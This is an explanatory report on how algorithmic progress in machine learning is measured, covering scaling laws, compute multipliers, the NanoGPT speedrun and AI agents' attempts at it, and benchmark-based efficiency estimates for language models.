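# Algorithmic progress in machine learning: how it is measured, and whether it brings more of the same or new kinds of ability

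## What algorithmic progress is and why it is harder to measure than hardware

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Models have improved partly because developers train them with far more computation than a decade ago, and partly because better methods and training data let developers get more out of each unit of computation. The growth in computation is fairly easy to track, but the improvement in methods is not.

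Algorithmic progress, as researchers usually measure it, includes the effect of better data. Where the difference matters, this report uses "model recipe" to mean a model's architecture, settings and training schedule, but not its data.

### How a language model learns

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says the largest training runs probably used more than 10^26 FLOP.

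Most of the evidence concerns language models, which are neural networks with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text, split into tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones), and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A procedure called an optimiser then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The result is a base model, which continues text well but does not yet behave like an assistant. Later training is called post-training. It includes both fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour led to success.

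Pretraining loss is the base model's average error in predicting text that it did not see in training. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is the same information on a different scale. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the losses of several OpenAI models on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, or perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.5. On average, GPT-4 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens.

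A difference of 0.08 looks trivial. It is not, and the reason lies in how slowly loss responds to compute.

### The scaling law and the efficiency gain

As compute grows, loss falls along a smooth curve. Researchers describe the curve with a fitted formula called a scaling law, which in its simplest form is:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much compute is used, because text is never fully predictable. The other term shrinks as compute grows. A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a longer version with separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, and if a developer divides the compute well between parameters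 and data, the longer version reduces to the one above.

The exponents are small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found an exponent of 0.093 for Transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They used an irreducible loss of 1.9, and they cite an exponent of 0.154 from an earlier study that used other data. Suppose, in round numbers, that E is 1.9, A is 100 and α is 0.1. A run of 10^20 FLOP then ends at a loss of 2.90, a run of 10^21 FLOP at 2.69 and a run of 10^22 FLOP at 2.53. Each tenfold increase in compute removes only about a fifth of the loss above 1.9, and halving it takes about 1,000 times as much compute.

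Now suppose a new method lowers A from 100 to 79.4 and leaves E and α unchanged. The new method reaches a loss of 2.53 with 10^21 FLOP, while the old one needed 10^22 FLOP. On a chart with compute on the horizontal axis, the whole curve moves left by a factor of ten. This factor, called the efficiency gain or compute multiplier, is the compute the old method needs for a given result divided by the compute the new method needs for the same result.

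Because the exponent is small, this number is very sensitive to changes in the loss. A method that lowers A by a tenth cuts the compute needed for the same loss by a factor of 2.9. An error of one per cent in measuring the reducible part of the loss shifts the estimated gain by about ten per cent.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over some chosen older method. A run of 10^21 FLOP with the improved method above has an effective compute of 10^22 FLOP, measured against the old method. Hernandez and Brown (2020) gave an early example in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They imagined scaling up the models of 2012, with more compute, more data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that", until those models matched the models of 2018. The compute of the largest experiments had grown 300,000-fold over those years, and the efficiency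 gain was 25-fold, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They call this the more speculative part of their paper, with good reason, because the factor of 25 comes from image recognition alone, while the largest experiments of 2018 included game-playing systems.

Researchers often state the pace of progress as a halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed for a fixed result to fall by half. With a halving time of h months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for language models is about 8 months, which gives a yearly factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Moore's law of chip improvement, usually stated as a doubling every two years, gives a yearly factor of 1.4. Over ten years, the two rates compound to factors of about 33,000 and 32.

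### Why hardware is easier

Hardware progress is easier to measure because chips from different years can be compared in the same units, operations per second and dollars. Makers publish the speeds, and buyers know the prices. A fair comparison doesn't require training a model, but it has to use the same number format for both chips, because recent chips reach their top speeds with shorter, less precise numbers.

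Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analyst's estimate that Nvidia's H100 chip is about three times as good as the older A100. According to leaked figures reported in the same article, GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips sustained a third of that rate, the training run used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate may be somewhat off, but calculating it doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

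Dollar cost is a less pure measure of algorithmic progress than FLOP. Entrants in DAWNBench, a public contest, cut the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown point out that this drop reflects better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware as well as better methods. Counting FLOP isolates the effect of better methods, so the literature on algorithmic progress relies on it.

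### Why methods resist measurement

There is no unit like the FLOP for measuring what a model can do. Researchers report progress in accuracy, translation scores, game ratings and loss, and equal gains on any one of these scales can represent different amounts of progress. Hernandez and Brown note that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. The first improvement cuts the number of errors about 500-fold, while the second cuts it by less than half.

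Efficiency estimates avoid part of this problem by holding performance fixed and comparing only the compute needed to reach it. But the result depends on the level of performance researchers choose. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), a high enough level makes algorithms appear to explain almost all of the improvement.

Loss is in some ways a cleaner measure, but it depends on the test text and on how the developer splits that text into tokens, so figures from different laboratories are not comparable. The floor, the lowest loss a model could reach, is also unknown, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose loss falls from 2.5 to 2.4 and the scaling exponent is 0.1. If the floor is 1.9, that improvement is equivalent to using about 6 times as much compute. The multiple is just under 4 if the floor is 1.7 and nearly 18 if it is 2.1.

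The cleanest test would be to train the old method with the new budget and measure how well it performs, but developers seldom do this. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million, and no company will spend that on a method it knows is out of date. An essay from the research group Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-4. The available data do not show what would have happened if someone had scaled it up tenfold with the techniques of its time.

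Researchers therefore use substitutes. Hernandez and Brown trained newer models only until they matched an old result. This takes little compute, but it cannot measure the value of a result that no earlier method had reached. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes a way to estimate the "compute-equivalent gain" of an enhancement. It compares a smaller model that has the enhancement with a larger model that lacks it but performs worse, ideally with the same architecture and training method. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain. If no such pair exists but there are results at several sizes, one can fit a scaling law to the models without the enhancement and estimate how much compute they would have needed to match the enhanced model. This estimate is an extrapolation, so its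 accuracy depends on the fitted curve.

Even rerunning an old method can mislead if it is tuned less carefully than the new one. For years researchers believed that Transformers trained much worse with stochastic gradient descent, an older optimiser, than with Adam, the newer standard. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that found only a very small gap once the settings were right, though they also report that they found the older optimiser nearly impossible to scale beyond small batches of data. Part of any measured gain may come from the extra tuning that the current method has received.

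Secrecy is another obstacle. To estimate an efficiency gain, an outsider needs to know the compute and, ideally, the training recipe, and laboratories have commercial reasons to withhold both. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that laboratories typically treat pretraining metrics as closely guarded trade secrets, and OpenAI acknowledged that its own disclosure would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Disclosures are also often incomplete. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from IT之家. That is a useful upper bound, but it does not give the compute used for any particular model. Bengio and colleagues call estimates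 of algorithmic efficiency highly uncertain because data are scarce.

Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, also become less useful as models improve. A test can compare an old method with a new one only if both get some of the questions right and some wrong. According to OpenAI, the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period were largely saturated around GPT-4, and testing GPT-2 on most modern ones would make little sense. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a recent case. The evaluation group METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would take. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, and METR estimated its task length at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

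Finally, method, data and scale change together. A new model usually has a different architecture, better data and a larger compute budget than the laboratory's last one. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so almost any trend over time is also a trend over compute. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, further complicates measurement. The small model needs little compute and appears very efficient, but the usual count leaves out the large model's compute. Epoch AI adds that this kind of gain does not extend the frontier. If a laboratory's largest run so far is 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets it reach the same ability with less compute, but does not improve the best result achievable with 10^25 FLOP.

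Post-training complicates the definition of algorithmic progress. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests that developers have shifted their focus from loss to reinforcement learning and better data, which might improve task performance much more than loss. If so, a new model's efficiency gain depends on whether one holds the loss or the task score fixed. Some valuable inventions do not change either measure. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, which carries out a central step of the Transformer faster and with less energy but leaves the number of operations unchanged.

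### Three shapes of improvement

The example with A = 79.4 assumed that a better method saves the same factor at every budget. This is a parallel shift, in which A falls while α and E stay the same.

A new method can also make the curve steeper by raising α, so that the saving grows with the budget. If the old exponent is α, the new one is α′, and the two methods perform equally well at a budget of C₀, the efficiency gain at a budget of C is (C/C₀)^(1−α/α′). Below C₀ the gain is less than one, so the newer method is worse. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* cites an experiment of this kind, in which a miniature Vision Transformer did not perform well with only the compute of a 1989 image-recognition network, so a researcher who tested the design only at that size would have rejected it.

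Or the method can improve the best result reachable with any amount of compute, which for loss means a lower E. The randomness of text sets a minimum loss for every method, but a particular method's weaknesses may keep its E above that minimum. In an image recognition example from Hernandez and Brown, the network VGG-11 reached a higher final accuracy than its predecessor AlexNet. But it was a step backwards when measured by compute saved, because it needed more compute to reach any accuracy that AlexNet could achieve.

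The table shows how the efficiency gain changes in each case. The old method has E = 1.9, A = 100 and α = 0.1. The parallel shift gives a threefold efficiency gain. The steeper curve has an exponent of α = 0.12 and meets the old curve at 10^18 FLOP. The lower floor is E = 1.8.

| Compute used by the old method | Gain from a parallel shift | Gain from a steeper curve | Gain from a lower floor |
|---|---|---|---|
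| 10^18 FLOP | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 | 10 | 9.4 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3 | 32 | 58 |
| 10^30 FLOP | 3 | 100 | about 1,000 |

At 10^21 FLOP all three methods perform about the same. At 10^24 FLOP the parallel shift can be distinguished from the other two, but the steeper curve and the lower floor differ by only about six per cent, well within the error of most measurements. The difference between those two becomes clear only at around 10^27 FLOP, a scale at which few developers will ever run an outdated method. So even a careful experiment may show that a gain depends on scale without showing why.

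### Quantitative and qualitative gains

These shapes allow a more exact definition of what it means for a method to bring something new. A gain is quantitative if the older method would have reached it with a feasible increase in compute, and qualitative if no feasible increase would have been enough.

What counts as "feasible" depends on the starting point. A researcher with a run of 10^18 FLOP can easily find 1,000 times more compute, but nobody starting from 10^26 FLOP can do so in the near future. Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that the compute of the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. A threefold saving at the frontier is therefore quantitative, since a developer could get the same result by waiting for a larger data centre. A millionfold saving would be qualitative even if it came from a parallel shift. A lower floor is the only case where the available compute doesn't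 matter, because in the example no amount of compute brings the old method's loss below 1.9.

Hernandez and Brown recognized this difficulty early. They suggest that DQN, a system that learned to play video games, could easily have needed at least 1,000 times more compute to play the board game Go as well as the later program AlphaGo. A comparison with brute-force search would give a number so large that it might not mean much, and in such cases they recommend looking at the whole curve instead. They also conclude that new capabilities are probably a larger part of progress than observable efficiency gains. This conclusion is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about training runs that nobody carried out.

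Abilities that look new to a model's users are not necessarily evidence of algorithmic progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that GPT-4 had between 100,000 and a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2. GPT-2 produced text that was grammatical but essentially meaningless, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science, law, history and programming. To anyone who used both, this was a difference in kind. But effective compute includes ordinary compute, and a developer who gets a startling new ability by training an old method with more compute has made no algorithmic progress. The dispute over emergent abilities, which appear in stronger models and could not be predicted from earlier trends, is mostly about how abilities look as models improve, so it does not settle what a given method contributed.

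The two questions are easy to confuse. Bengio and colleagues write that algorithmic advances make better use of compute and "can also enable qualitatively new capabilities". Their example of efficiency is GPT-5, which outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Their example of an ability that emerged suddenly is adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step. This may well be a qualitative gain, but establishing that would require knowing how large a model would need to be to add the same numbers without writing out the steps, and whether anyone could afford to train it.

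## Comparing the compute that different models need for the same score

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress directly by choosing a level of performance, such as a certain accuracy on a test, and finding the model from each year that reached it with the least training compute. They then plot the base-10 logarithm of that compute against the release date and fit a straight line. If the line drops by one unit a year, the compute needed falls tenfold a year, and if it drops by half a unit, the compute falls by a factor of about 3.2.

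This requires comparable scores and a compute figure for every model, and for recent language models both are hard to get.

### Image classifiers from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown avoided the problem by training the models themselves. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs from public code, mostly with the suggested settings, and counted how many passes through the training images each needed to match AlexNet. They calculated the compute by multiplying the number of passes by the number of images and the operations per image.

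By 2019, the network EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet for the same score. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, or risen by a factor of 1.7 a year. Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same period. The table splits the gain of each network that held the efficiency record into fewer passes and less work per pass, both relative to AlexNet.

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in work per pass | Total gain |
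|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more than two and a half times as much compute per image as AlexNet, but it needed so many fewer passes over the training data that it reached the same score with less total compute.

Few later estimates are this well controlled, but the result still depends on small choices. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The learning rate, which sets the size of the optimiser's steps, also affected the result. Under the usual schedule, many networks reached the target accuracy at exactly the 31st pass, when the rate dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule,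 which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

For a harder target on the same images, efficiency improved at almost the same pace, doubling every 17 months. Progress was faster in translation, where the Transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a factor of about four a year. The pace in one field is therefore a poor guide to the pace in another, and progress in language models has to be measured separately.

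### The NanoGPT speedrun

The cleanest current case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text as fast as possible. They may change the architecture, the optimiser, the settings and the low-level code, but they must all train on the same web text, FineWeb, and official runs all use eight Nvidia H100 chips. None of the gain in speed can therefore come from newer chips or a better text collection.

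The starting program took about 45 minutes. By April 2026, after 82 records, the time was under two minutes, and METR puts the whole speed-up at 33-fold. Most of the speed-up came in the first eight months or so. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record was down to three minutes by January 2025, a 15-fold gain. METR found that contestants made these early gains overwhelmingly by importing or adapting techniques others had already developed, so the 15-fold gain mostly measures how far the starting program was behind the state of the art.

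From January 2025 to April 2026 the time fell by another 57%, which is roughly a doubling of speed per year. No single record contributed more than 8%. METR considers most of these later changes original, so this rate is the better guide to how fast people find new ideas, at least for one small model.

In July 2026 METR estimated how much human work the progress takes. Two prolific contributors said that six of their records had taken 142 hours, for speed-ups adding up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were too low for the six records with known hours, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% speed-up, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, halving the training time takes 69 successive cuts of 1%, which is about 1,100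 hours or $170,000.

The labor needed for a given improvement hardly changed as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, although one would expect good ideas to get scarcer. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The labor estimate is also probably too low. One of the two contributors estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and discussion, on top of his hours on individual records, while METR's total for everyone's work on all 82 records is only 1,650 hours.

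### What AI agents added

METR then gave AI agents the same task and compared them with human researchers using what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and the researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

The runs started from record 78, at 85.56 seconds, and each had a budget of up to $10,000 for the model and its experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held up when retested. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve. The expenditure horizons of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were $2,300 and $3,300. These amounts depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. If a 1% gain from human work costs $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120.

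The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted those responsible for about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's. He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips. He rejected a trick that stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, because it was too specific to this contest. The agents spent most of their effort adjusting settings.

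METR's setup was wasteful, spending 70 to 90% of most budgets on experiments, and developers have released stronger models since. Other agent systems have also lowered the live speedrun record. Wang (2026) reported in June that an AI system from the company Recursive had cut it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a 3% gain worth about $7,500 of human work at METR's price. It is not always clear how much such systems do alone. The company Prime Intellect intervened around 100 times while running two agents on the speedrun, though most of these interventions were only checks on what an agent was doing.

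### What seconds on a small model can show

Contestants can lower a speedrun time without reducing the number of operations, for example by using 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer or loading data faster. The 33-fold speed-up is therefore larger than the efficiency gain in FLOP. Measuring the gain in dollars inflates it further, because computing has also become cheaper. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy, whose code the speedrun started from, calculated that matching GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold drop, or 2.5-fold a year.

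The larger limitation is the speedrun's small scale. Even at full speed, eight H100s perform only about 10^18 operations in a minute and a half, a hundred-millionth of what the largest training runs use. Some speedrun inventions do work in larger models, such as the optimiser Muon, which is now widely used. But results at a single size cannot show whether an improvement shifts the curve in parallel or makes it steeper, and so whether a 1% saving would grow or vanish in a model a thousand times larger.

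### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

For larger models, Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from August 2025. They were trained with about the same amount of compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b took about the same compute to train. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A technical summary, *gpt-oss-20b*, puts the newer model's training at about 210,000 H100-hours. Nvidia rates the H100 at just under 10^15 16-bit operations per second, and at 40% of that rate the total is 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, however, the newer model uses only 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters for any one token, so the same compute is enough to train it on about 14 trillion tokens, nearly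 50 times as many as GPT-3.

Epoch AI uses the relation between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's models without reasoning training to estimate how much compute the older approach would have needed for the higher score. The compute needed for the same score fell by an estimated factor of two to five each year. Over a little more than five years, this compounds to a factor of between 40 and 4,000, so a model built the old way would have needed between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP.

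The older models on Epoch AI's line came out over several years, during which their methods improved. The line includes that improvement in the effect of compute, which makes the estimated gain too small. Other factors could make it too large. gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning before answering, so it uses more compute on each question, and it may also have learned from the output of larger models. MMLU appeared in September 2020, after GPT-3, so only later developers could prepare for it.

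### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single test rarely lasts as long as MMLU did. To compare models over longer periods, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, which Epoch AI publishes in rescaled form as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They adapted a method that educators use to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

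score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 extra points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

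A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them, along with the slopes, until the formula fits the known scores as closely as possible. If one model took an easy and a medium test, and another took the medium test and a hard one, their scores on the medium test put all three tests on the same scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models, each tested on at least four benchmarks. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so the researchers gave the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

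The published index has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian fit, which gives each score a range of uncertainty. On the current scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. GPT-6 Astra led with 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

One number cannot describe a model completely. For example, Claude models score higher on a software benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and lower on one that involves images. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula explains about 81% of the variation in scores, which is good enough to track broad progress.

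### From capability scores to an efficiency gain

The formula uses no information about compute or dates, so Ho, Denain and colleagues could bring these in afterwards. Their main approach assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

C = k·ln(F) + b

A model's capability can be written as k ln(F) + b, where F is its training compute, k is the value of extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. The estimate of k comes from families of models that Meta trained in several sizes with the same recipe and data, so that b is constant within a family and any difference in capability comes from compute. The average across the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families was k = 0.168, which can then be used to calculate b for every other model. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach the same capability fell each year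 by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The estimate depends on k, which comes from just 12 models. Using only the Llama 2 models would give a gain of 4 times a year, and using only the Llama 3.1 models would give 20 times, because extra compute seemed to help the Llama 3.1 models less. Ho, Denain and colleagues do not know why. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50 times a year. The researchers left out distilled models, but including them changes the central estimate only to about 5 times a year.

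As a check, an ordinary regression of capability on both compute and release date put algorithmic progress at a factor of 20 a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. This estimate is uncertain because later models also tend to use more compute.

They also tried the direct method, which was to take a narrow band of capability, find the first model in it, and then look for later models in the band that used less compute than any before them. If at least three models qualified, they fitted a line. Over ten bands, the median estimate was that the compute needed fell about 10-fold per year, but estimates for single bands ranged from 2 to 400. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave 300. Moving it up by 0.1, which kept two thirds of the range the same, lowered the estimate to 10.

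*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) relies mainly on the direct method. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with a different index, the average of ten benchmarks compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, and covered models from 2023 to 2025. For each of twelve score thresholds, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median gain across thresholds was 16 times a year. The geometric mean, weighted by his confidence in each threshold, was 57 times a year, which the title rounds to 60.

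Scher calls this catch-up progress. Catching up is easier than going first, because the first developer to reach a level shows that it is possible, and later ones can train on the output of the first developer's model. So a gain of 16 times a year in catching up does not mean that the leading laboratories get 16 times more out of their largest runs each year.

| Estimate | Method | Central gain per year | Range |
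|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | GPT-3 against gpt-oss-20b on MMLU | none given | 2 to 5 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Value of compute from Llama families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Cheapest models in a capability band | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Scher | Cheapest models above a score threshold | 16 | 2 to 30,000 |

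The ranges in the last two rows are the lowest and highest single results, not confidence intervals. Scher's best guess, after considering other work, is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

### Too few points on the line

Scher's threshold of 45 gives a result of 30,000 times a year, which plainly does not measure progress. The line there covers only six models and less than seven months. The first model was xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with roughly a tenth as much. Scher points out that nobody discovered how to cut compute tenfold in that week. Without this threshold, the weighted mean drops from 57 to about 25, but the median barely changes, which is a good reason to prefer the median.

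Grok 4 and GPT-5 are an even more extreme pair. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. The gap reflects the two companies' different choices. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* suggests that OpenAI kept GPT-5's training small partly because market pressure left no time to scale up its post-training.

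Short intervals magnify errors in the yearly rate. If a compute estimate is wrong by a factor of two and the models are a month apart, the yearly rate is wrong by a factor of 2^12, or about 4,000. If they are five years apart, it is wrong by only 15%. The long interval between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b is the great advantage of comparing them, though the comparison has faults.

Errors in the compute estimates don't cancel out, because the method picks the model with the lowest compute at each score. A model whose compute is underestimated is therefore likely to be picked, while an overestimate usually drops out unnoticed. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave gains of around 200-fold a year because a few database entries were wrong.

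Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were driving Scher's results. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted mean fell to 44, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still maintained, rightly, that a method whose results vary so widely is unreliable. Scher fairly replied that most of the estimates, even towards the low end, are well above the threefold yearly gain he had previously believed. Shah agreed that threefold is too low for catching up.

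One pair of models from the Chinese company Alibaba supports a high estimate of the rate of progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it, though it was trained with about a tenth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed for the same score would fall by a factor of at least 40 a year. Part of the newer model's advantage comes from long reasoning, and it costs more to run on the same tests. But the two base models were also very close in ability before any training in reasoning, so reasoning cannot account for the whole saving.

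### Training to the test

Every estimate that relies on benchmarks is also biased because developers can train a model on material that resembles a known test, which raises its score by more than its general ability. Developers could not do this for tests that did not yet exist, so a newer model may match an older one's score with less compute partly because of such training. METR found a similar problem in the speedrun. When it started agents from a record set in 2024, some applied later contestants' improvements from memory, and METR did not count those runs as evidence.

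Scher's index is especially prone to the problem because it gives a lot of weight to recent benchmarks and to tasks in which a model uses software tools. Two years earlier, hardly anyone trained models for such tasks. Scher defends the weighting by arguing that these are the tasks people now care about. The weighting is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a useful model will cost next year, but it makes old models look worse than they were at what their developers wanted them to do.

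Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to measure the bias. They counted a benchmark as a target if any of eight leading developers had ever reported a score on it, then estimated each model's capability separately from targeted and untargeted benchmarks. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. The capability estimates were 0.12 units higher on the targeted benchmarks, which is two or three months of progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant.

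This is less reassuring than it sounds, because with k at 0.168, a difference of 0.12 units is equivalent to a factor of two in compute. If newer models had that advantage over models a year older, the main estimate would fall from 6 times a year to about 3. The test also cannot detect any practice that helps equally on both groups, such as training on many mathematics problems. Epoch AI's essay concludes that correcting for the bias should lower the estimates only slightly, since models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks, but its author admits that he cannot quantify the effect.

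The bias may also be strongest for the models whose training compute is best known. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train more aggressively towards benchmarks. Outsiders usually know the size and training data of these models, so the models often end up on the lines. One example is EXAONE 4.0, a Korean model with only 1.2 billion parameters. It is a key point on the line for Scher's threshold of 25. That line implies a gain of 210 times a year and is one of the two to which Scher gave the most weight. Shah looked at the same chart and could not explain that model's result.

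## Separating compute from methods by statistical fitting

A statistical fit can use models at every level of performance, whereas tracking only the models that reach one level with the least compute discards most of the evidence. Researchers write a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, amount of training data and publication date, and a computer finds the coefficients that bring the predictions closest to the measured losses. The date coefficients show how much the loss fell for reasons other than size and amount of data.

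Erdil and Besiroglu took this approach to image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Their main result, given in Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, is that across about a hundred models, better methods had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They then joined Ho and colleagues to do the same for language models.

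### The data and the formula

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers, and tested 25 models themselves. The test texts were two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, and an older collection called Penn Treebank. They could use only the 231 models for which they had the loss, publication date, number of parameters N and training dataset size D. They then kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more.

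Their starting point is the scaling law with separate terms for parameters and data:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

They assume that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more as time passes, at a steady exponential rate. If Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference year, the formula becomes:

L = E + A·N^(−α)·e^(−a(Y−Y₀)) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−b(Y−Y₀))

The new coefficients, a and b, measure how fast the two terms shrink each year when N and D stay the same. The main fit sets E to zero because the data were too noisy to determine it. A fit that included E gave a similar rate of progress.

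The fit can separate the effect of size from the effect of date only if some models were unusually large or small for their year. Suppose training datasets had grown exactly fourfold every year. Two fits, one with β = 0.03 and b = 0.038 and the other with β = 0.05 and b = 0.01, would then predict almost the same losses, because the data term shrinks by about 8% a year in both. But better methods would cut the data needed by a factor of 3.5 each year under the first fit and only 1.2 under the second.

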